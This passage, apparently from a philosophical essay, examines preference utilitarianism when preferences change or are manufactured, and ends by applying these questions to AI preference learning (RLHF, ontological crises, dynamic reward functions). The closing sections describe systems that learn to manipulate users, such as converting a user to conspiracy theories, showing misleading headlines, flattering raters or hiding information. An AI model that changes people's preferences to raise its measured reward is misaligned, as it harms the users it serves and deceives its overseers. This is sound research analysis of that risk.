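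This question avoids the need for a common scale for her present and future values. But it leaves the decision entirely to her present self, and her curiosity about a life may have little to do with how good it will be. It is even less useful for a utilitarian who has to decide for other people, because an official can't choose a housing policy by asking whether he wants to find out how the tenants will change. Officials need evidence about how people's ratings are likely to change, and may reasonably rely on surveys that would seem too impersonal to a couple deciding whether to have a child.

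Under Bykvist's standard, two lives can be compared even if the person living one can't imagine the other, because the standard uses only the rating she would give each life while living it. This settles which life is better, but someone who has to choose between them still needs to predict her later ratings.

### Attitudes towards other times in one's life

Bykvist later applied his standard to different periods of the same life in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (2022), where he calls it diagonalism. It implies that a period is good for someone if and only if she favours it during that period. Moreno (2025) replies in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* that this leaves out attitudes that matter.

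She takes an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a person lives adventurously when young and quietly when old. The young self gives the adventurous period 10 and the quiet one −5. The old self gives them −3 and 7. There are then at least three ways to score the periods:

| Ratings that count | Youth | Old age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of a period made during it | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| All ratings made during a period | 5 | 4 | 9 |
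| All ratings of a period, whenever made | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Diagonalism uses the ratings in the top row. Moreno thinks the other two rows answer different but legitimate questions. Adding up all the ratings a person makes during a period shows how well off she is at the time, while adding up all the ratings she gives that period, whenever she makes them, shows how good the period is for her.

Moreno's argument depends on what the young self's −5 means. It may mean only that he would hate to live quietly now, in which case he has no objection to living quietly later and diagonalism gives the right answer. But he may also mind that he will live quietly later. Moreno sees no reason to ignore this attitude merely because it concerns another time. She suspects that diagonalism seems plausible because people tend to imagine the first attitude.

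Bykvist's main counterexample is a woman who, when young, rates her youth at −2 and her old age at −4, and when old rates them at 2 and 4. If we add up all the ratings of each period, both score zero, although she dislikes her life when young and likes it when old. Moreno answers that the equal scores show only that the two periods are equally good for her. If we instead add up the ratings she makes during each period, the total is −6 when she is young and 6 when she is old, so she is better off when old.

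They disagree less about whole lives. Bykvist accepts that if a woman falls into a coma just before the book she has worked on for years is published, its publication still makes her life better, though it doesn't make her better off at any particular time. He leaves open how much such attitudes count, and suggests that it may depend on how long they last, how they arose, how closely connected the person's earlier and later selves are, and how valuable the things she wants are. Bykvist therefore also faces Pettigrew's problem of setting the weights when he assesses a whole life.

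Moreno's argument also affects Ana's choice. If Ana marries, the single life she rates at 6 will never happen, so the argument gives no reason to count that rating. But the marriage she now wishes for, and rates at 7, will happen. If that wish counts, it strengthens the case for marriage.

### When one policy changes many people's preferences

A government faces the same problem on a larger scale whenever a policy will change what people want. Suppose a town of 1,000 people is deciding whether to close its centre to cars. Everyone now rates a centre with cars at 5 and one without at 2, and these ratings will last if the cars stay. If the town closes the centre to cars, everyone will come to rate a centre without cars at 6 and one with cars at 3.

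Every resident would oppose closing the centre to cars if surveyed before the decision, but would support it if surveyed after the closure. By the ratings people would give while living with each policy, closing the centre scores 6,000 and keeping the cars scores 5,000, so the town should close it even though every resident is now opposed. If their present ratings count for half, closing scores only (2 + 6)/2 × 1,000 = 4,000. The two policies tie when the present ratings have a weight w of 0.25, because 6 − 4w then equals 5.

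Mistakes about the scale also become more serious. When a utilitarian adds up the ratings of many unconnected people, she can hope that some are too high and others too low, so that the errors roughly cancel. But if closing the centre led everyone to express satisfaction 25 per cent more strongly than before, the errors would not cancel. Each 6 would be worth only 4.8 on the old scale, so closing would score 4,800 and the town should keep the cars.

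Some residents may never adapt. If 100 of them would always rate a town without cars at −5, closing would score 900 × 6 − 100 × 5 = 4,900, again less than 5,000. The town therefore has to predict whose preferences will change and how. And if each resident could choose how much weight to give their own present and future selves, two people with identical ratings could count differently. A resident who gave all the weight to her future self would add 6 to the score for closing, while one who gave it all to his present self would add only 2. So a utilitarian who wants to treat people equally needs one rule for setting everyone's weights.

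Similar problems arise for nudges, which are policies that steer people's choices without forbidding any option. By one test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers approve of it by their own standards. Pettigrew discusses a worry raised by Paul and Cass Sunstein that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. If a careers service nudged Aneri into the police, she would probably be grateful later, but so would someone who had no interest in either job before being nudged the same way. Pettigrew proposes using his weighted sum as the test instead. With equal weights for Aneri's two selves, policing scores 5 and conservation 7, so the nudge fails despite her later approval.

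Unanimous wishes can even lead a town round in a circle. Bykvist gives an example with three periods of one life, but the same ratings could describe 1,000 people's attitudes to three policies:

| Policy in force | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Under policy A everyone wants C, under C everyone wants B, and under B everyone wants A. If the town always did what its residents wanted, it would never stop changing its policy. On Bykvist's standard each policy scores 2 for everyone who lives under it, so the town would pay for each change and gain nothing from it.

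## Whether preferences may be satisfied by changing or creating them

In the choices about marriage, careers and town centres, people's preferences changed as a side effect. Someone could also change preferences on purpose, so that more of them are satisfied. Suppose the town is still deciding whether to keep the orchard. Keeping it scores 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. Now suppose the mayor has a pill that reverses a person's preference about the orchard without changing its strength. The town could give the pill to Ana, who wants the trees kept, then fell the orchard and score 10 + 4 + 4 = 18. It would also score 18 if it kept the orchard and gave the pill to the two neighbours instead.

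The formula therefore ranks either pill far above a decision that takes people's wishes as they are. It scores a match the same way whether the facts were changed to fit the preference or the preference was changed to fit the facts, because it counts only how strong each preference is and whether the facts match it. Even if lost preferences still counted, the pill for Ana would score 18 − 10 = 8 and the pills for the neighbours 18 − 8 = 10. AI systems that learn people's preferences can have the same incentive to change them.

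### When changing a preference seems right

Zinke asks whether a preference utilitarian should accept satisfying people's preferences by changing them. If Ann prefers an apple to a banana, we would normally give her the apple, and if Ben is starving, we would give him food instead of making him want to die. But Zinke thinks it would be wrong to insist on always changing the facts instead of the preferences.

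In one of Zinke's examples, Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents can't satisfy this wish, so they should try to interest her in painting, sport or perhaps punk. Later, Ann is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants to go to the mountains, he wants to go to the sea, and they can afford only one trip. If each preference has strength 5, either trip scores 0, but if one of them came to share the other's preference, the trip they both wanted would score 10. Zinke thinks that if they ask a friend for advice, the friend should try to bring this about.

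These cases show that changing a preference can be better than leaving it frustrated, but not that it is as good as satisfying it, since nobody can make Ann a star or send the couple to both places. The methods are also mild. A friend who praises the sea, unlike a pill, gives Ann something to think about and leaves her free to disagree.

Zinke considers the objection that people also have preferences about their preferences. Suppose Ann's wish to be a star has strength 10, and her wish that nobody interfere with it has strength 6. If her parents replace the first wish with an equally strong and satisfied desire to paint, she scores 10 − 6 = 4. Zinke replies that her parents should remove her wish for non-interference first, so that she scores 10. If the series of higher-order preferences has no end, they should change all the relevant ones at once. A preference that nobody interfere with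 this very preference would block the method, because removing the preference would frustrate it, but the other gains might outweigh that loss.

This reply works only if lost preferences do not count. Ann wanted her parents not to change her mind at all, and they still go against this preference if they first make her stop having it. Someone who thinks that Tom's sister's old preference about the house still matters should say that Ann's 6 is frustrated even after she has lost it.

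The objection that persuades Zinke uses an imaginary preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's frustrated preferences and creates preferences of the greatest possible strength for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person will passionately want it to be even. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she will want that too. The formula implies that we should connect ourselves and everyone else to the machine, which strikes Zinke as wrong. She reacts the same way if the machine can only alter existing preferences.

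Zinke concludes that preference utilitarians need a further principle to say when changing preferences is legitimate. She suggests, as an example, satisfying people's actual preferences first and changing them only if that is impossible. This gives the expected answers about Ann and the machine, but she doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. The natural justifications appeal to autonomy, or to the idea that a person should be the author of her own preferences, and neither has value in itself under the theory. She therefore thinks preference utilitarianism is at best incomplete.

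A utilitarian might defend the principle as a useful rule, because people who expected others to tamper with their wishes would be anxious and trust each other less. This is a good reason for officials not to experiment with pills, but the machine would remove the anxiety along with every other source of frustration.

### Preferences made to order

Three less extreme cases test the same idea, since the machine might seem absurd only because of the fish and the dinosaur.

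In Parfit's case of the addictive drug, you wake each morning with a very strong new desire for an injection, which you can satisfy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an essay on an online forum, quotes Parfit's account of why adding up desires favours taking the drug. You would rather not be an addict, and you will always regret becoming one. But these wishes may be far weaker than each morning's desire, partly because the addiction causes you little inconvenience beyond having to carry supplies.

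Suppose the morning desire has strength 8 and the wish not to be an addict has strength 3. We can count each once a day for 10,000 days, about 27 years, and ignore the rest of your life, which the drug does not affect.

| Rule | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactions minus frustrations | (8 − 3) × 10,000 = 50,000 | 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 |
| Frustrations only | −3 × 10,000 = −30,000 | 0 |
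| Which whole life you prefer | Not preferred | Preferred |

The result in the top row holds only if the morning desire is more than twice as strong as the wish, because the drug both adds a satisfaction and turns a satisfied wish into a frustrated one. With strengths of 5 and 3, you would score 20,000 with the drug and 30,000 without it. Parfit's case easily meets this condition, since he can make the craving as strong as he likes.

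Christoph Fehige describes a case without the regret. Someone gives Kate a pill that makes her want a certain tree to be red, then paints the tree red. If her new desire has strength 10, this is 10 better by the formula than leaving both Kate and the tree alone. Fehige thinks it does no good. If we count only frustrations, both outcomes score 0. Kate's preferences about her whole life may not settle the matter, because she may not care whether her life includes a wish about a tree.

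The forum essay considers a person with much more to lose. It adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines being married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these attachments. In the essay's version, he would then want only to learn about the world, and would spend his days happily reading about science. He would not be deceived about anything. He has a good life now, but by every general measure of how satisfied he is with his life, the pill would make it better.

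According to the essay, the pill would be worse for Arneson if he would rather keep his attachments. A utilitarian can reply that people are often mistaken about what is good for them, for instance when they ignore how they will feel later. But someone who ignores next year's toothache ignores an attitude he will have. If Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the attitudes that favour taking it, so he is not ignoring anything he will feel.

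The author also doubts that a moral ban on manipulation would solve the problem. If the pill really were better for Arneson, the ban would require us to withhold a benefit from him for reasons unrelated to his good. And a ban that applied only to our own actions would give us no reason to stop someone else from slipping him the pill.

### Adapting to what one can get

People's preferences also adjust to their circumstances without any pill. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation. People typically come to think less of what they cannot have, without intending to. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which someone deliberately tries to want what is within reach, as a Stoic might.

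He also distinguished adaptation, which tends to reverse when the options change, from learning, which does not. Suppose a woman moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city. If she would prefer the country again after moving back, her preference follows her situation. If she would still prefer the city, she has probably learned something about it. This test can fail, because someone who takes up painting out of resignation may come to love it so much that she would not return to singing even with a new voice.

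The economist Amartya Sen raised the problem in connection with poverty. People who have long been deprived may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting and take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on their desires makes them look better off than they are. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in India who had no reliable supply of clean water and had not thought of their situation as unjust or unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that we should ask what people are able to do and be, as well as how far they get what they want.

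Suppose a girl has a preference of strength 10 for going to school, but her village has no school. She contributes −10. If she stops wanting to go, she contributes 0, and if she then develops a preference of strength 5 for staying at home, she contributes 5. Her situation has improved by 15 according to the formula, although nobody has done anything for her.

A utilitarian can reply that schooling might lead the girl to form stronger desires and satisfy them. If it would add 20, the village should build the school even though she no longer asks for it. Someone who, like Fehige, sees no good in creating and satisfying a preference cannot give this reply, because it relies on new preferences. Asking what she would want if she were informed helps if she gave up because she thought girls could not learn mathematics, but not if she knows all about schools and has stopped caring.

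Not all adaptation is regrettable. An athlete who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess seems better off than one who spends forty years wishing she could run. In "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009), Donald Bruckner argued that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that these are the ones the person endorses on reflection. Zinke mentions that her principle could instead use Bruckner's endorsement or Elster's distinction between deliberate and unconscious adaptation, but she fears that preference utilitarians could not justify those versions either.

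Elster's distinction also counts against her own advice about Ann. If Ann's parents steer her towards painting so that she forgets about pop music, her preference changes without her choosing it. Bruckner's test permits this if Ann later approves on reflection. But people may also approve of preferences that an oppressive upbringing gave them. The girl who now likes staying at home, for example, may sincerely say that she is glad she stopped wanting to go to school.

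Heathwood shows how far one can judge tastes without such a test. He argues that refined tastes are usually worth having, because people get bored with dull things and tend to want fine things more intensely. But someone who will never be able to afford concerts or elaborate dinners is probably better off with simpler tastes. If a frustrated love of concerts counts as −9 and a satisfied liking for background music counts as +4, the simpler taste is better by 13. This is sensible advice for someone who has to live on a small income, but it gives a government that could subsidise the concerts a poor reason to leave people as they are.

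### Counting only frustrations

A more systematic way to avoid these results is to give no credit for creating satisfied preferences. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, calls this antifrustrationism and writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." On this view, other things equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, and having a frustrated one is worse.

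This explains Kate's case, and it explains Parfit's if you wish not to be an addict. If you did not mind becoming one, the drug would leave your score unchanged, so it would neither benefit nor harm you. The idea also has some appeal in everyday life. We give a thirsty person water because she is thirsty, but most of us would see no point in making someone thirsty so that we could give her water.

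The best-known problem with the view concerns the value of a life. Imagine a woman who has 1,000 satisfied preferences of strength 10 and one frustrated preference of strength 1, perhaps to see the northern lights. Her life scores −1, while never existing would have scored 0, so a world of people like her would be worse than an empty one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* lists eight published critiques of the view, by Gustaf Arrhenius, Nils Holtug and others.

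The view does not imply that we should kill this woman, because death would frustrate her preference to go on living and many others. The Center for Reducing Suffering defends several related views of well-being, and points out that they can explain how a premature death makes someone worse off. It adds that a life can be worth living and protecting for its overall positive effects, even if it has no positive value in itself. These points make the view less grim in the actual world, where there are many frustrations to prevent, but they don't help in a world where everyone is as fortunate as this woman, because people there have hardly anything left to do for one another.

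Antifrustrationism is also less effective against manipulation than it first seems. It removes the adjustment machine's reason to create new preferences, but gives it a strong reason to delete frustrated ones. If lost preferences do not count, deleting everyone's frustrated preferences reduces total frustration to zero, and no outcome can be better than that. The mayor's pill for Ana would then be as good as any other option.

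The forum essay proposes a broader group of theories, called preference-affecting views, which favour satisfying preferences but are neutral about creating satisfied ones. Some philosophers think we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people, and these views extend that idea to preferences. The author argues that a theory can explain why the attachment pill is bad for Arneson only if it counts some of his original attitudes as frustrated and doesn't let the new ones fully make up for the loss.

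One version counts only preferences that exist now. It firmly rules out the pill, but also excludes the frustrations of anyone not yet born. Another counts only preferences that will exist whatever we choose, which still leaves out the suffering of a child whose existence depends on our choice. The author rejects both and prefers a version that can count these frustrations. The author also recognises that such views give people less reason to prevent human extinction, because they don't count the loss of satisfactions that future people would have had.

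### Asking which whole life a person prefers

Parfit suggested ignoring the daily cravings and counting only global preferences, those about a life as a whole. You would rather live without the addiction, so on this view a life without it is better for you, even if the drug would satisfy a desire every morning. This also explains why few people want to acquire many easily satisfied desires. Heathwood notes that Parfit's label for the rival theories, "summative", is slightly misleading, because a theory restricted to global preferences could also add up their satisfactions and frustrations.

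The suggestion works for the drug because your global preference stays the same, as you oppose the addiction beforehand and regret it afterwards. The attachment pill would change Arneson's global preferences too. Beforehand he prefers a life with Sam and philosophy, and afterwards he would prefer a life of reading about science. He would favour whichever life he was living, perhaps the second more strongly. To condemn the pill, we have to give priority to the preferences he has before taking it, which the marriage example showed is hard to justify. A further pill could restore his old attachments, and he might then judge that taking the first one was a mistake.

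A utilitarian who counts only global preferences also has to ignore some of the clearest cases of frustration. An animal that wants to get out of the rain presumably has no preferences about its life as a whole, so its wish would not count. The utilitarian could count local preferences for animals and global ones for people, but would then have to explain why a person's wish to be dry should count for less than an animal's.

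### Whether the pill must count as a benefit

Heathwood is less worried about where desires come from. Suppose a late-night television advertisement makes someone want a vacuum cleaner that also cuts hair. Often the desire will have vanished by the time the machine arrives, and on Heathwood's concurrentist theory the purchase then does no good. If the buyer still wants the machine but cannot afford it, getting it may benefit him in itself but leave him worse off overall, because it frustrates his other desires. If he can afford it and remains delighted, Heathwood thinks we should accept that it is good for him.

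Heathwood holds that saying he doesn't "really" want the machine, or that the desire conflicts with his true self, can only mean that it conflicts with many of his other desires. This is a good answer to snobbery about advertising, but it does not apply to the attachment pill, which leaves no old desires for the new ones to conflict with. Heathwood explicitly set Parfit's drug aside in that paper.

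Dale Dorsey replies in "Preferences and Prudential Reasons" (2019) that preference theories lead to the absurd result only when combined with other, disputable premises. Suppose his pilot, Faith, would satisfy equally strong preferences by becoming an astronaut or by taking the pill that makes her content to remain a pilot. This gives her equally good reason to do either only if equal benefits give her equally strong reasons, whether they come from preferences she already has or from ones her choice would create. We can deny that premise and still hold that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. Dorsey thinks Faith owes it to herself to become an astronaut.

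This seems a good defence of a theory of well-being, because such a theory need not tell anyone what to do. It is much less useful to a utilitarian, who already accepts something close to the premise that Dorsey disputes. If the outcomes are equally good, she cannot say that Faith, or anyone deciding for her, has more reason to choose the tests.

Arneson, who thinks that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, believes that no theory based purely on preferences can escape the problem. In his original example, the pill would leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. A preference theorist could avoid concluding that the pill benefits him by saying that we cannot compare how well off someone is before and after such a complete change. Arneson points out that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should then be neither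 glad nor sad for the friend's sake, but most of us would be sad.

Judging by the friend's old preferences would explain the sadness, but it gives an awkward result when we reverse the case. Suppose a man who wants only television and mindless work accidentally takes a pill that makes him love his family and philosophy. By his old preferences this is a loss, yet many people would be glad for him. Being sad in the first case and glad in the second seems to require believing that some things are more worth wanting than others.

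The forum essay weakens this argument by having the pill make Arneson want to read about science instead. That is not a worthless way to spend one's life, but it still seems wrong to tell a man who loves Sam that he would be better off reading. Part of the objection to the pill is therefore that it overrides what he cares about, whatever it puts in its place. A preference theory can perhaps account for that part, but it can't explain why we are glad when the man gives up television, unless he had some wish to change.

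In a reply to a comment on the essay, its author says that people who change their preferences through repetition and practice generally want to, so the change can satisfy preferences they already have. This distinguishes a student who makes herself listen to opera from someone whose parents have secretly drugged her into liking it. It doesn't help with the case of the village girl, who never chose to stop wanting school.

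### Which rule fits the cases

We can compare the rules on three cases where many people have clear reactions. They think that Ann's parents should steer her towards painting, that giving Kate her pill does no good, and that Arneson should refuse his. Suppose Ann's wish to be a star and her new desire to paint each have strength 10. Suppose Arneson's attachments have a total strength of 80, all satisfied, and his pill would replace them with satisfied desires of total strength 200. Each cell gives the score with the change and then without it.

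| Rule | Ann | Kate | Arneson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactions minus frustrations, ignoring lost preferences | 10 / −10 | 10 / 0 | 200 / 80 |
| Satisfactions minus frustrations, including lost preferences | 0 / −10 | 10 / 0 | 120 / 80 |
| Frustrations only, ignoring lost preferences | 0 / −10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Frustrations only, including lost preferences | −10 / −10 | 0 / 0 | −80 / 0 |

No row matches all three reactions. Only the view in the bottom row implies that Arneson should refuse, and it gives Ann's parents no reason to do anything, because her dream remains frustrated even after she has forgotten it.

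It helps to multiply strength by duration in the bottom row, as Skow does for a whole life. If Ann would otherwise spend fifty years longing to be a star, but her parents interest her in painting after two, her frustration falls from 500 to 20. If Arneson has had his attachments for twenty years, taking the pill scores −1,600 and refusing it scores 0. Kate's case still comes out at 0 either way. The rule therefore fits all three reactions, and someone who trusts them can adopt it.

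The rule has serious drawbacks, though. It implies that the world of people who each have one small unfulfilled wish is worse than an empty world, and it brings back the problem of Tom's house, since it counts what his sister used to want. It also gives the village a reason to build a school for the girl who once wanted to go, but no reason to build one for her younger sister, who has learned from the start not to want to go.

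Anyone who finds the empty world unacceptable has to give created satisfactions some weight. They might count for a tenth of their strength, while existing preferences count in full. The pill would then score 20 − 80 = −60 and refusing it 80, so Arneson should refuse. But if the pill gave him new desires with a total strength of 2,000, it would score 200 − 80 = 120 and he should take it. The forum essay rejects such compromises for this reason. A utilitarian who accepts one can say that only an enormous gain would justify replacing what a person loves, but cannot say that no gain ever would.

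## How the difficulties appear when machines learn human preferences

Nobody can write down in advance everything people want from a chatbot or a video site, so designers of AI systems estimate preferences from people's choices or ratings and train the system to do whatever scores well by that estimate. Preferences for things that do not exist, and preferences that someone can change, cause trouble for these designers just as they do for preference utilitarians.

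### Estimating a reward function

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes how people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. A video site can skip the comparisons and treat each click as a reward.

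The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has reward a and answer B has reward b, the model assumes that people choose A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If people choose A half the time, the rewards are equal, and if they choose it 73 per cent of the time, A's reward is higher by 1. The rewards depend only on how often people choose each answer, so they don't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one that people express just as consistently. If Ana and her two neighbours are the raters, and the "answers" are to keep the orchard or to fell it, two of the three choose felling, so its reward is higher by about 0.69. But the preference utilitarian's formula favours keeping the trees, because Ana cares more than both neighbours together. Gârbacea makes a related complaint. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent want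 careful qualifications, a chatbot that learns from the average will be direct with everyone.

Choices also reflect more than preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that a system may conclude from people's behaviour that they prefer clickbait, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Hunger, mood and false beliefs also affect the system's estimate of their preferences. In Heathwood's terms, the estimate measures what people want in the merely behavioural sense, which may differ from what attracts them. Carroll and colleagues therefore say the estimate captures a person's "cognitive state", meaning everything about her that affects how she would rate things at the time.

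The procedure assumes in two places that this state stays the same. First, developers collect ratings at one time and rely on them later, but Gârbacea notes that a novice who becomes an expert will want different explanations. Second, the usual training objective contains a single, fixed reward function, so it does not account for how the system's answers may change the way people rate later ones.

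### When a better model of the world lacks the thing valued

The pilgrim who wants to please a god that does not exist can reconsider what he wants once he learns the truth. An AI system needs a procedure for doing this, and de Blanc (2011) tried to supply one in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

De Blanc considers an agent whose goal refers to states in its model of the world, which he calls its ontology. For example, designers might want the agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms as classical physics describes them. If the agent later adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain such atoms, and the goal would no longer rank the states in that model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Designers could prevent it by giving the agent a goal about its sensor readings, which it will have whatever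 physics it accepts. He rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for changes in the world, and the agent may find ways to manipulate them.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

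The translation matches each new square with one or more old squares, using probabilities where the match is uncertain. A good translation should let us use either model in place of the other. If we translate a position in the new model into the old one, work out there what happens when the agent moves left, and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The two models should also give matching predictions of what the agent will see. De Blanc measured the total mismatch in both directions and used a program to search for the translation that minimized it. The table below shows the best result from ten runs, with the value each new square gets from the agent's goal. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing on the third square of the old corridor.

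| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates well, since the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. The correct translation of the other goal depends on why the designers chose old square 3. If they chose it because it was one step from the right end, it should become new square 4, but if they chose it because it was two steps from the left end, it should become new square 3. The method leaves out this reason because the program compares only how the two corridors behave.

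De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped others would improve on it. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) concerns an AI that tries to serve a person whose model of the world differs from its own. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, the AI can find nothing in the world whose happiness would satisfy her preference.

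Wentworth's explanation is that people's values depend mostly on latent variables, which are things a person infers rather than observes directly. We infer another person's happiness, and even the presence of a tree, from the patterns of light that reach our eyes. An AI that plans with a person's own model of the world will repeat her mistakes. If it plans with a better model, that model may contain nothing that matches the things she values. Wentworth asks which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's head, and what "correspond" means.

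The difficulty also affects preferences about things that exist. Imagine an AI that shows a man pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. He ranks a world low if he notices a mass grave in a news photograph, but the pictures usually show no sign of the genocide, so the AI may learn that he wants genocides kept out of the news. Asking him to rank the AI's possible actions is no better, since he can't foresee all their effects, and some may involve ideas he lacks, just as someone in the Middle Ages lacked the idea of genetic engineering. Nor can the AI learn everything from his behaviour. He may care about the happiness of people his choices will never affect, in which case his choices provide no evidence that he cares.

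Heathwood's theory that it is enough to believe a preference is satisfied would remove the problem. The AI would only have to make the woman believe that ghosts are happy, which it can do whether or not ghosts exist. But it could also make her believe that her children are happy when they aren't, and Wentworth starts from the assumption that she wants them actually to be happy.

De Blanc's method might lead to much the same result. Because it matches states that produce similar observations, it could translate "the god is pleased" into whatever made the pilgrim think so, such as a full church and a feeling of peace. An AI that then filled churches would be pursuing something the pilgrim never wanted for its own sake. The alternative is to translate every real state into "the god is not pleased", which gives the AI no guidance.

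One commenter on Wentworth's post argues that people often discover that something they valued does not exist, and that the AI should learn which response to the discovery they would endorse, rather than have its designers impose a general method of translation. This seems right for the woman whose friend has died, since she can probably say what she would want instead of the dinner. It is harder to apply to the pilgrim, who might want to pray for guidance, because his views about how to revise his preferences depend on the same mistaken model as the preferences themselves.

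Most of what people want is less troublesome than gods and ghosts. Wentworth notes that the concept of a tree describes a pattern found in many places, and that examining one tree helps predict what others are like. Even an alien with very different concepts could notice this. So an AI that learned Ana's preference about the orchard could probably find the orchard in its own model, though it might still have to ask whether replanted trees would count.

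### Why measured reward can favour changing the person

Engineers usually describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Engineers train the system to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

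Carroll and colleagues add a person who can change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states
- A, the system's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from world state s and cognitive state θ to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′
- Rθ(s, a, s′), the reward for a step as judged by a person in cognitive state θ

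An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. Treating θ as part of the state would not settle whether to use her present or later judgement. She can have opinions now about what the system should do to her later, when she may think differently, and keeping θ separate makes it possible to write down both judgements.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then stops, he goes back to normal. His ratings of each action depend on the state he is in:

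| | Rating of showing conspiracy theories | Rating of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks receive a reward at each step from the user as he is at that step. Under this rule, the system's totals for Bob are as follows:

| Number of steps | Show conspiracy theories throughout | Do nothing throughout |
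|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 200 = 100 | 30 |
| 10 | −100 + 900 = 800 | 100 |

With a horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. By his original ratings, ten steps of this policy score −1,000, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. The system needs no separate objective to control Bob, because it learns to predict and use his reactions like any other part of the environment.

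This way of scoring is close to Bykvist's standard, which judges each period of a life by the attitudes the person has during it. Carroll and colleagues note that the scoring makes sense only if the ratings of Bob's two selves share a scale and can be added. Bob could correct the total by rating conversion much lower than −100, and a defender of the scoring might say he would do so if conversion were really that bad for him. But he would have to lower the rating further for every extra step the system plans ahead. If he may exaggerate to get his way, so may the conspiracy theorist he would become, and neither would have any reason to stop.

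Even a small gain per step can create this incentive if the horizon is long enough. By converting Bob, the system loses 110 in the first step, because it gets −100 instead of 10, and gains 90 in every later step. If the converted Bob rated conspiracy theories at only 11, the gain would be 1 per step, and converting him would still be worthwhile over 112 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two reward functions, where actions have predictable effects and the person cannot change back. If the system can get a higher average reward per step after the change than the best average without it, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person.

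Shortening the horizon therefore seems an obvious precaution, since it removes some forms of influence. A system that plans one step ahead will leave Bob alone, and a system whose training covers only ten steps cannot learn a form of manipulation that takes 20. But the same limit would prevent it from learning to teach someone a difficult subject.

A short horizon can also leave out the later harm from influencing a user. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site rates ordinary articles 6 and a misleading headline 10, but rates everything 1 after seeing one misleading headline. A system that looks one step ahead chooses the misleading headline. Over five steps, showing that headline first gives a total of 10 + 4 = 14, while showing only ordinary articles gives 30. A system that plans over all five steps will avoid the misleading headline until the last step, when losing the reader's trust can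 no longer lower the total. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

A short horizon does not help either if people give their ratings afterwards. Bob gives a rating of 100 if the system first shows him conspiracy theories once and converts him, but only 10 if it does nothing. The system therefore gains by influencing him even if it looks only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think that the standard training of chatbots resembles this case, because raters compare answers after reading them. The chatbot may then learn to flatter raters, sound authoritative or hide information.

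Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, whose case has exactly the same mathematical structure as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once she is energetic she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people who think the system should leave Bob alone will be less sure about Diana. Any rule based only on the ratings and the effects of actions has to treat the two cases alike, so the designers must also judge which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that designers might use, and find faults in all of them.

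### Evidence from simulated users and from real people

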